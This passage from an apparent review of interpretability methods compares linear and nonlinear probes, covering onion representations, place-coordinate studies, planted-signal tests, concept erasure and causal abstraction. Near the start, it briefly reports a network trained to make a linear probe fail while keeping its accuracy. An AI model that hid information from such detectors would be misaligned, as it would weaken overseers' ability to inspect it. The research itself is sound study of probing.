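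Networks can also be trained to produce such codes. In a follow-up experiment, a network learned the same eight properties while being rewarded for making a linear probe fail to detect countries. The linear probe ended with an AUROC of 0.519, and an MLP probe with 0.974. The network still had at least about 95% accuracy on every property.

### Storing a sequence by magnitude

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a nonlinear code that nobody had asked for. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. One would expect the network to use separate directions for each position in the sequence. The smallest networks instead used the same directions for every position and stored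 each symbol at a different scale:

h = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

where e₁ is the vector for the first symbol and the scales s₁, s₂, … shrink quickly. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the largest layer before it can read the next.

Two symbols, x and y, each +1 or −1, can be stored in one activation as x + 0.4y. The possible values are −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. The sign gives x. As the value rises, y alternates between −1 and +1, so no single threshold can recover it. Subtracting x leaves 0.4y, whose sign gives y. The network does this when it repeats a sequence. It receives each symbol it produces as its next input, so it can subtract that symbol.

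Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final vector. One of them copied the peeling procedure. These are their accuracies in per cent:

| Size of the vector | Linear | MLP | Peeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 4 | 97 |
| 128 | 31 | 55 | 100 |
| 256 | 89 | 98 | 100 |
| 1,024 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

At size 64, the MLP barely outperformed the linear probe. An MLP can in principle approximate the peeling procedure, but this one did not learn to. An intervention supports the account that the network stores the symbol at each position at a different scale. Swapping a symbol at its position's scale made the network produce the intended sequence 87% of the time, while swapping linear subspaces worked at most 1% of the time.

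Networks seem to use the onion code only when they are short of space and have a suitable way to read it. Larger networks stored each position in its own subspace. When Csordás and colleagues stopped feeding the network's output back into it, networks of size 64 could no longer peel the onion, and a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. The researchers suspect that large language models face similar pressure, because they pack many features into the residual stream, though they did not test this. But language models also need to look up information in any order, which an onion representation does not allow.

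### How the reader shapes the code

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the linear maps in a transformer force it to store features linearly. Under their theorem, any feature the model reads through a linear map must lie in a subspace that stays the same in all contexts. But the theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover, so it can't show that all features are linear. A feed-forward layer can read features that its hidden units recover only in combination, as in the country example.

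In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear last layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some runs the network still arranged numbers in circles, and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear last layer therefore permits representations that a linear one would not. However, the network may have left the last part of the division to the MLP, in which case the activations did not yet contain the answer in any useful sense.

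Evidence for nonlinear codes in large models is weaker. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, such a vector worked even though applying the model's last layer to the intermediate activations did not recover the answer. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, and the paper concludes that the model encodes it nonlinearly. But the only linear methods it tried were the model's last layer and a version of it that could only rescale and shift each activation. An ordinary linear probe, which learns its own directions, might have recovered those answers too.

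The paper's control task still kept the researchers from wrongly counting the colours of objects as decodable in all six models. The MLP had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but it did at least as well on the control, with 88% to 99%.

### The disagreement over place coordinates

Two studies from 2023 reached opposite conclusions about whether language models store the locations of places linearly. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the names of about 40,000 places around the world and 20,000 in New York City. They compared linear regression with MLPs that had 256 hidden units. These are the R² values on held-out places:

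| Model | World, linear | World, MLP | New York, linear | New York, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.897 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.359 | 0.312 |

Gurnee and Tegmark called the improvement minimal and took it as strong evidence that the representation is linear. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) probed GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion) for the coordinates of cities. They found that MLPs consistently beat linear probes, especially on GPT-Neo, and said that this contradicted the earlier result.

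The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions, because Gurnee and Tegmark focused on how much the linear probe recovered and Chen and colleagues on how much it missed. On Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset, the one most like Chen's, the MLP also outperformed the linear probe on all three Llama models and explained 13% to 19% of the variance that the linear probe did not.

The studies also measured error differently. Chen and colleagues used the distance along the Earth's surface, because squared error treats 180° east and 180° west as far apart although they are the same line of longitude. This may favour MLPs. Suppose a model linearly stores the coordinates x, y and z of a place on a globe. Latitude is then arcsin z, and longitude is the angle of the point (x, y). An MLP can learn to convert x, y and z into degrees, but a linear probe cannot. As with the days of the week,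 training a linear probe to predict x, y and z instead would show whether this explains the gap. The jump in longitude at 180° probably matters less, because few cities are near it.

Another possible cause is that Chen and colleagues' training stopped short of the best linear probe. They had to use gradient descent because linear regression has an exact solution for squared error but not for distance on a sphere. They also averaged the activations of all tokens in a prompt that included the city's administrative district, while Gurnee and Tegmark used the last token of the city's name. An MLP may have been better than a linear probe at combining the name with the district.

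The smaller models may also store locations less cleanly, since Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes worked better on larger models. But the MLP's advantage on the world dataset was about the same at 7 billion parameters as at 70 billion, so size alone is not an obvious explanation.

A linear probe that predicts cities' locations well may not have found coordinates stored in the model. If the model has a direction for each country, the probe can weight each direction by that country's latitude and longitude and place every city at the centre of its country. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data, the probe's error on Llama-2-70B rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where random guessing gives 0.5. The probe therefore learned some of the geography from its labels, but it still placed cities in the omitted countries much better than chance.

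### Do linear tools favour linear features?

Most tools for finding features look for directions. A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents ages, temperatures and colours along curved shapes. Sparse autoencoders split such shapes among many features, each responding to part of the range, so examining the features one at a time rarely reveals the curve. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping features, but grouping by direction would miss an onion representation, which uses the same directions for every position. Csordás and colleagues warn that common intervention methods have the same limitation, because they change only linear subspaces.

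The convention of using linear probes adds to the bias. Yang and colleagues, for example, used linear probes for their main experiments even though MLP probes had been more accurate in preliminary tests, partly because both led to the same conclusions. When many researchers make that choice, few studies measure what linear probes miss.

The choice of labels can bias the results in either direction. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first because they trained them to predict quantities that the model did not represent cleanly. They found better labels by looking at sparse features. In the research on Othello, the wrong labels made a linear feature look nonlinear.

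Still, many researchers have directly compared linear probes with MLPs, and they mostly found small gaps for properties of words, social bias, the approximate size of numbers and the locations of places. A feature stored like the puzzle's countries would have produced a gap of about 0.5 AUROC, which would have been hard to miss. The bias towards linear tools therefore can't explain much of the evidence for these properties. It matters more for properties that nobody has thought to label, and for codes like the onion representation that an ordinary MLP can't read either. The clearest examples of features that linear probes cannot read come from small networks, but few researchers have searched large ones with tools that could find them.

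## What a failed probe shows

Early probing papers often took low accuracy to mean that a representation lacked a property. Belinkov quotes several, including one by Adi and colleagues, who drew this conclusion but added that the property might be present without being encoded in a useful way. They were right to add this, because if a model gives every prompt a different representation, no information in the prompt is lost. A failed probe can then show at most that the property is hard to recover, and the probe may have failed for other reasons.

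### Causes of failure and their checks

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe family cannot express the right function | Train nonlinear probes of several kinds |
| The labels do not match the way the network stores the property | Relabel the data, guided by individual hidden units or sparse features |
| The information is at another layer or token | Repeat the probe at every layer and at several tokens |
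| There are too few examples | Plot the score against the amount of training data, and work out the smallest effect that the test set could reveal |
| Training ended far from the best fit | Compare the training loss with that of a constant guess, and try other optimisers and random starting points |

The linear probe failed on Othello-GPT because its labels were wrong, but the choice of token can matter just as much. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B while it reasoned in writing about puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, a probe recovered that answer 18% of the time, about the rate of guessing. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. The layer mattered too. Just before the model named a wrong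 candidate, a probe for that candidate was at chance on layer 16 and 91% accurate on layer 20.

A small test set can hide a weak signal. At 353 positions just before a wrong candidate, the probe for the final answer scored 22.1%, where guessing gives 18.6%. On a larger set of 883 positions, it scored 23.2% against 18.7%. The excess over guessing was similar, but only the result on the larger set passed the threshold of three standard errors that Han and colleagues had fixed in advance. An excess of 3.5 points would have needed about 1,100 positions to pass. The larger set also includes positions after the model had named the answer, so the signal itself may have been a little stronger there. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives a way to estimate how many examples a comparison needs.

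Poor training can make an expressive probe fail where a simple one succeeds. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.893 on Mistral's activations for prompts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, while an MLP had only 0.699.

Han and colleagues had a more extreme case when they returned to their puzzles with a probe that applies attention to all the text so far. They trained 12 of these probes to predict the candidate that Qwen3.5-4B was about to name, and the loss fell for only 2. Their simpler probe had predicted that candidate with 97% accuracy, although with the model's thinking mode off. They held that "a probe that does not train is not a null", so they reported no result for the attention probes.

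A probe that fits its training data but fails on new data doesn't show that the information is absent either. Han and colleagues also looked for the final answer in activations from before the model had begun to reason. As they increased the size of the probe, training accuracy rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 16% and 19%, close to chance. The largest probe had enough capacity to memorise the training set, so the failure was probably not due to a lack of capacity. The model may not have worked out the answer yet, or the probes may have needed more examples to find it.

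Sometimes a probe fails because the model has not yet computed the answer. This may explain the five cases in *Steerable but Not Decodable* in which even the MLP could not recover answers that the model gave with the help of a task vector. The later layers could evidently work out those answers from what the activations held. If the task asked for a country's capital, for example, the activations may have held the country's name but not yet the capital.

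### Planting a known signal

A researcher can test for several of these problems at once by adding a signal to the activations and retraining the probe:

new h = h + α × (a fixed vector for the correct label)

Here α sets the signal's strength. If the probe misses the planted signal, its failure on the real activations is no evidence that a signal of that strength is absent. If it finds the planted signal, it had enough data and was trained well enough to detect a signal of that kind.

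Han and colleagues planted the correct candidate's embedding at three strengths. At each strength, they measured the accuracy of the probe for the final answer just before the model named a wrong candidate. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 19%.

| Planted signal | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| 3% of full strength | 24.9 | 21.7 |
| 10% | 31.7 | 28.9 |
| 100% | 97.5 | 86.7 |

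The probe would have detected a signal at a tenth of full strength in either model. It could not detect much weaker ones, since on Llama it scored lower with a 3% signal than with no signal. On a second task, logical deduction, the probe detected the full-strength signal but scored at chance when the signal was a tenth as strong, so a failure on that task would rule out only a strong signal.

It helps to run this test before looking at the real result. Han and colleagues did this when testing whether activations at the end of an exam question already held the model's eventual answer. Their first probe missed the planted signal, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative and changed how they represented the four options. The new probe recovered the signal 88% of the time when it was planted at a tenth of full strength. They tested the real activations only after this, and the probe scored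 26.6% against a chance level of 25%.

The planted signal should be about as strong as the signal the researcher wants to claim is absent. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), detection became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times the size of the measured one, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

The form of the planted signal also matters. Han and colleagues planted theirs along a known direction, and they note that the model might encode its answer differently. A researcher who suspects a nonlinear code could plant one, for example by giving each case a random feature x of +1 or −1 and a second feature y equal to x times the label, and adding the two along separate directions. The label is then the exclusive-or of x and y, so a linear probe should miss it. An MLP that also misses it is too small,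 too poorly trained or trained on too little data to rule out such codes.

### Information that survives erasure

A failed linear probe supports only the narrow claim that the property is not linearly decodable at this layer and token, with these labels and this much data. Research on concept erasure has repeatedly shown that a property can remain in a representation even when one classifier fails to recover it. Erasure methods change a representation until some classifier can no longer recover a property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Researchers can then train a different classifier on the result to check whether the property is gone.

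Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a recurrent network to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained a second classifier, the adversary, to predict an attribute of the tweet's author from the network's representation, while training the network to make the adversary fail. The attributes were gender, age and a proxy for race based on location and wording. Each had two equally common values, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

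For race and sentiment, the adversary's accuracy had fallen to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training. The new classifier beat chance in every setting:

| Task | Attribute | Accuracy without an adversary | Accuracy after adversarial training |
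|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

The adversary and the new classifier belonged to the same probe family, so expressiveness can't explain the difference. It probably arose because the network kept changing to defeat the adversary's current weights, while the new classifier could fit a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, gave the adversary more influence on training, and used several adversaries at once. With five, the new classifier's accuracy on race and sentiment fell to 54.8%, but no method removed the attributes completely.

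Later methods edit the representations of a finished network. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) takes one step, which makes the average representation of each class the same. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can reach a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. But in the exclusive-or example the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a small MLP would still recover the label perfectly.

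In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) measured what linear erasure leaves behind in 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased gender, safety or sycophancy from each model's middle layer and trained a new MLP with 128 hidden units on the result. On average, the MLP still beat always guessing the majority class by about 18.6 points after LEACE and about 14 after INLP. Linear erasure did hide sycophancy from the MLP, so the average for gender and safety after LEACE must have been more than 25 points.

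Some of what remained after LEACE was quite simple. When Avitan and colleagues also removed the two directions in which the classes differed most in spread, the MLP's lead fell from 18.6 points to 8.9. The countries in the puzzle classifier are an extreme case because they affect only the spread along their axis, not the average.

Nonlinear probes can mislead in the same way. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase gender from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector. Before erasure, every kernel classifier they tried separated male-associated from female-associated words with over 99% accuracy. They designed each erasure to defeat one kernel, and afterwards a classifier with that kernel averaged 59% for the polynomial kernel, 69% for the RBF kernel and 49% for the sigmoid kernel. Yet an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97% after each erasure,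 and a polynomial kernel with different settings scored 98% after the polynomial erasure.

The sigmoid classifier stayed at 49% whichever kernel Ravfogel and colleagues had used for the erasure, while a linear one scored between 54% and 65%. A small MLP recovers the information almost perfectly, so a researcher who moved from a linear probe to the sigmoid one and took its failure as confirmation that the information was gone would have been wrong. Trying several kinds of nonlinear probe is therefore safer than trying one.

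Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* why kernel erasure protects so little. Kernel erasure stops linear classifiers that work on one expanded set of features, but leaves patterns that are nonlinear in those features. They tested erased representations with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the best score. On fine-tuned BERT, even the most thorough earlier method left that score 12 to 14 points above chance, while their own method, Obliviator, reduced it to chance.

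Avitan and colleagues tested Obliviator on their 13 models, with limits on how much it could damage other properties. The new MLP still beat the majority guess by 2.7 to 4.3 points on average. Their best method reduced this margin to zero when they allowed three points of damage. They say this result holds for a fixed way of probing and doesn't guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. Failures by more probes can make it less likely that the concept is recoverable, but can't rule it out. With the encrypted label, every probe a researcher could train would fail even though all the information is present.

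### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A score may also be low because the input itself reveals little about the property. *How High Is 0.6?* therefore compares each score with a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input, as well as with a floor from simple features, like the one for disc placement in Othello. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and a probe recovers this share of it:

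share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The paper tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several studies of the same effect. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, σ². The true effects also vary between studies, with variance τ². The transformer has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter, because the ideal weight for each study is 1/(σ² + τ²). The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight. The floor came from the sampling variances alone and the ceiling from the variances and estimates together. Both could be computed exactly because the data were artificial.

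The paper then changed the data so that sampling error, which had typically made up 31% of the variance in a study's estimate, made up 71%. These are the R² values for the largest model:

| Data | Score | Floor | Ceiling | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| More sampling error | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The raw score fell by more than a third, but the probe recovered a slightly larger share of what was available. The score fell because the estimates had become too noisy to determine τ² well, not because the representation was poorer. Comparing the probe only with the floor would have made the representation look worse. With linear predictors, adding the activations to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 on the original data but by only 0.31 on the noisier data.

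The transformer's own predictions did get worse. Its error rose from within 3% of that of an ideal estimator that knows τ² to more than twice that estimator's error. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because the data now contained less information about τ². The transformer may also have made worse use of what it represented, which the probe's score can't measure.

Headroom can disappear in two ways. If the property hardly depends on the hidden variable, the floor rises towards the ceiling, and a high score is easy to get without inferring anything. If the input hardly reveals the hidden variable, the ceiling falls towards the floor, and even a perfect representation would give a low score. In the experiment, most of the change was of the second kind, since the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08.

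Outside artificial tasks, the ceiling is hard to measure. A researcher has to train a predictor on the full input, and that predictor can fail for the same reasons as a probe. If the estimated ceiling is too low, the probe's share of it looks too high. Most papers that probe language models set the ceiling to 1, which can only make the share too low. A low score, such as the 0.22 that a linear probe on Llama-2-7B reached for places in New York City, could then reflect either a poor representation or place names that reveal little about location.

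### When a failure is informative

A probe's failure is evidence that information is absent to the extent that the probe would have succeeded if the information had been there. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, which studied whether the paths an image takes through a vision model reveal anything about the model's mistakes beyond what its outputs reveal. One test compared an MLP probe on the outputs with an MLP probe on both the outputs and the paths. When they planted a signal worth about 0.007 bits, the test missed it in all 20 runs in each of two settings. The test would fail with or without a signal of that size, so its failure is no evidence of whether one is present.

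They also compared the real data with versions in which they reassigned the paths among images with similar outputs. In one setting, this test found the planted signal in 11 of 20 runs and gave no false alarms in 20 runs without it. At those rates, a failure would roughly halve the odds that a signal of this strength exists, which is useful evidence but far from proof that the signal is absent.

Pradhan and Goley (2026) report an unusually well-supported negative result in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. They gave language models workplace conversations about venture capital, marketing or public health, in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source reported either valid statistics or impossible ones, such as a confidence interval far too narrow for the size of the study. They trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt in Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B to tell valid from impossible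 statistics, then tested the probes on a different subject area. The AUROC was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.56 for OLMo.

Several checks make this failure informative:

- Probes at the same token and layer could tell sound methods from nonsensical ones across subject areas, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.92.
- The result for statistics stayed near chance at every layer, and an MLP did no better.
- When the models saw the claim on its own, probes trained on venture capital and tested on marketing, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.78 to 1.00. In the conversation, the same tests gave 0.50 to 0.64.
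- The models' behaviour fitted the result. Across six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to a source's influence as valid ones did.

The test on isolated claims is much like planting a signal, except that the model produces the signal in its own encoding. The test shows that the probes can detect this encoding when it is present, which planting a vector chosen by the researcher could not show.

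Even so, the result only concerns a signal shared by several subject areas. A probe trained and tested within one area might still succeed, even if only by recognising particular numbers. A failure at the last token of the prompt also doesn't show that the models could no longer detect the problem, since they can still attend to the statistics while generating a response. In the venture capital conversations, doubts about the impossible interval appeared in 16% of Qwen's written reasoning and 12% of OLMo's, though both models often still endorsed the source afterwards.

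## What a successful probe shows

If a probe predicts a property well on held-out data, the activations contain information about that property. The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show how much the model's computation contributed to the prediction, which depends on how hard the task would have been for the probe without the model.

### The argument from computational difficulty

Suppose a language model reads a 300-digit product of two primes, and linear probes recover the binary digits of the smaller prime, even when neither prime appeared in the probes' training data. Factoring a number this large with standard methods takes an enormous amount of computation, and a linear probe only adds up weighted activations. The model must therefore have done nearly all of the factoring, unless it had memorised the answers.

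If an MLP probe succeeded, the model would deserve almost as much credit. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units performs a few million multiplications, far too few to factor the number on its own. A researcher therefore has little reason to worry about the probe's expressiveness on a task this hard.

The choice of probe still affects what the researcher can conclude about the form of the answer. Suppose the label is the remainder when p is divided by 3. An MLP can work this out from the binary digits of p. Adding the digits in even positions and subtracting those in odd positions gives a total with the same remainder as p, and about 500 hidden units can convert that total into the remainder. A linear probe can't do the conversion. The MLP's success would therefore show that the model had found p, or something equally useful, but not that it had calculated the remainder.

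When a task is easy, an MLP probe's success is little evidence that the model itself computes the answer. For example, an MLP with two hidden units can compute the exclusive-or of two features, so a probe that predicts it may show only that the activations preserve both features.

| Task | If a linear probe succeeds | If an MLP succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a word in the prompt | The model preserved the word | The model preserved the word |
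| Exclusive-or of two features of the input | The model combined the features | The model preserved the features |
| Factor of a large number | The model factored the number and stored the result linearly | The model did most of the factoring |

A successful probe is therefore evidence of the model's computation only to the extent that the task requires more than the probe could compute from the input. This argument only works if the task is hard on the examples tested. In the knapsack problem, for instance, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Some cases are very hard, but on many lists, taking the items with the most value per kilogram is nearly optimal. A probe that predicts the best total value on such lists may be reading a rough estimate rather than an exact solution.

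The argument also doesn't cover answers that the probe can memorise. MLPs learned random word tags from examples, even though no rule predicts those tags. For most properties of language, nobody knows the minimum computation needed. Researchers have to estimate it by training the same kind of probe on the input, and if that baseline trains badly, they will overestimate the model's contribution.

### Properties that a model encodes but does not need

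A linear probe can succeed at finding a feature that the model doesn't use. In Pythia, for example, a linear probe could tell whether a subject was plural before the model could choose correctly between "is" and "are". Some early researchers thought that a linear probe's success did show what the model uses, and were more wary of complex probes. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, which warned that a more complex probe might infer features "not actually used by the network".

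Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that their task doesn't require. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the three answers. Two other versions contained only singular subjects or only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary data. They trained an MLP with 200 hidden units to predict each property from the networks' sentence representations.

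These are the probe's accuracies, in per cent, for a recurrent network that averages over the words of a sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points across four networks and three properties. The probe can't have kept its accuracy by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in its training data.

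Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and about the same whether or not tense had varied in training. The control wasn't perfect, since the automatic labels for tense agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time, and other verbs in a sentence could have a different tense.

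An artificial task avoids these problems. Ravichander and colleagues gave a network pairs of letter strings, and it had to determine whether both strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. This held for probes with 10 to 1,000 units per layer, so limiting the probe's size would not have prevented it. Shrinking the network helped more, because smaller networks did the task equally well but kept less information about c.

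If a property is easy to extract from a model's representations, that may still be some evidence that the model uses it. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which models were more likely to make predictions consistent with a property if it was easier to extract. But this is a correlation across properties, so it can't establish that a model uses any particular one.

### Exclusive-ors of unrelated features

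A network may even compute a property for which it has no apparent use. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, took statements about the locations of cities, together with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B could almost perfectly predict the exclusive-or of whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not".

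A linear probe given only the two features can get at most 75% of cases right. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probe did no better than that. By the argument from difficulty, the trained model must have combined the features itself.

The dataset had only about 3,000 statements, and Marks conceded that the training and test sets were not independent, because a statement could be in one and its negation in the other. This overlap can't explain the high score, because a statement and its negation had the same name in front and therefore had opposite labels. A probe that recognised the city would have tended to get the answer wrong.

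This result may not generalize. In the discussion of Marks's post, one researcher tried the names "Alice" and "Bob" with positive and negative Amazon reviews on a different model. Probes detected each feature with more than 90% accuracy, but detected the exclusive-or of the two with at most 75%. Another researcher found that, in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, accuracy on the exclusive-or exceeded 75% only at the last layer and only at one point in training.

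One explanation is that features interfere with each other. If the same attention heads carry two features, each feature may come through slightly differently when the other is present. With features x and y, each +1 or −1, the representation might be

h = xa + yb + 0.2xyc + …

where a, b and c are perpendicular directions of length 1. The last term is small, but a linear probe can recover xy by giving c a large weight, provided little else varies along c. The model has then computed the exclusive-or, but only as a side effect. In a simulation with random networks, another participant found that exclusive-ors became decodable if the input contained many copies of each feature, but not otherwise.

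Such side effects can make a successful probe fail on new data. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for x on examples in which y is always 1. Then xy equals x, and the probe will use both directions in proportion to their strength. Its score is

x + 0.2 × 0.2xy = x + 0.04xy

If y changes to −1, the score becomes 0.96x, and the probe still works. But if the exclusive-or were as strong as x, the score would be x + xy, which is zero whenever y is −1. In Marks's data, the two original features appeared among the first three principal components, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onwards. This difference in strength may be why linear probes often still work on new kinds of text.

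### Matching a network to an algorithm

The usual way to test whether a model uses a property is to intervene on its activations. Causal abstraction does this systematically, by comparing the network with an algorithm that it might be carrying out. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable v. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, moves the part of the activations that supposedly holds v from the second run to the first, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Since v may be spread over many activations, the researcher trains an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to collect it in a few coordinates:

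new h = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with v's coordinates taken from the second input)

The alignment map serves as a probe, and researchers again have to decide how expressive to make it. Most use a rotation, which is linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved under mild assumptions that if φ has no limit, any network that performs a task passes this test for any algorithm for that task. The most important assumptions are that every input has a different representation at every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. The map can then compute v from the representation, as a sufficiently powerful probe could, and store it in one coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can produce whatever activations give the required output. The network can therefore pass the test without computing anything like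 v.

Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find any variable in any network, and there is no principled way to choose a level of expressiveness in between. Sutter and colleagues point out that the same problem arose in the debate over probes and was never solved.

One of their experiments used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable records whether the second sentence repeats the two names in the same order or in reverse. They trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, interventions on untrained models changed the output as the algorithm predicted in 100% of test cases, although these models could not do the task. The theorem does not cover such models, because it assumes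 that the network performs the task.

Linear maps gave more plausible results on the largest model, where their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, though they can't justify the preference formally. However, the linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

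In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. Linear maps aligned the network with the algorithm much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which would suggest that the variables are easiest to find in the early layers. With nonlinear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. Nonlinear maps also reached more than 80% on untrained versions of the network. But one algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small, so a theorem that some map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

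The best reply to the dilemma also relies on the difference between whether a map exists and whether it can be learned. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it failed. Ordinary held-out sentences did not reveal this failure because they contained the same names as the training data. A map that works only for familiar names is poor evidence of a general algorithm, just as a probe that works only for familiar words is poor evidence of grammar.

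Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect such worries to an old dispute in philosophy about when a physical system carries out a computation. An early answer required only some mapping from physical states to computational states, and critics objected that this made such claims trivial. Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as a stricter standard, but agree that loose limits on the mapping would allow too many claims about representation. They suggest judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. Another approach is to write a limit into the definition of a representation, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does by using linear maps that cannot amplify the vectors they act on.

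### Linear interventions can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Suppose the neuron's activation, g, is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". Suppose also that the activation along another direction, n, makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is negative for both, say −1.

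Suppose an alignment map uses the diagonal between the two directions. The intervention then replaces g + n with its value from the other sentence and leaves g − n alone. For "man", g + n is −4 and g − n is −2. For "woman", g + n is 2. Swapping in the value from "woman" leaves g − n at −2, so g becomes 0 and n becomes 2. The verb becomes plural, as if the model made verbs agree with gender. This happens because the map combines a direction that encodes the input's gender with one that controls the verb, although the model never connects them.

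Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a map of this kind in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. A similar map appeared to find the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which is a much more plausible variable. Swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. (Other components may have compensated for the deletion.)

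Probes have an advantage over alignment maps, which learn from the effects of their own interventions, so their training favors any intervention that produces the right output. The Othello probes learned only to predict the board, yet edits along their directions still changed the moves as the rules require. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that a probe's direction could also change an unrelated output by coincidence, but its training does not favor such directions.

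### What counts as a world model

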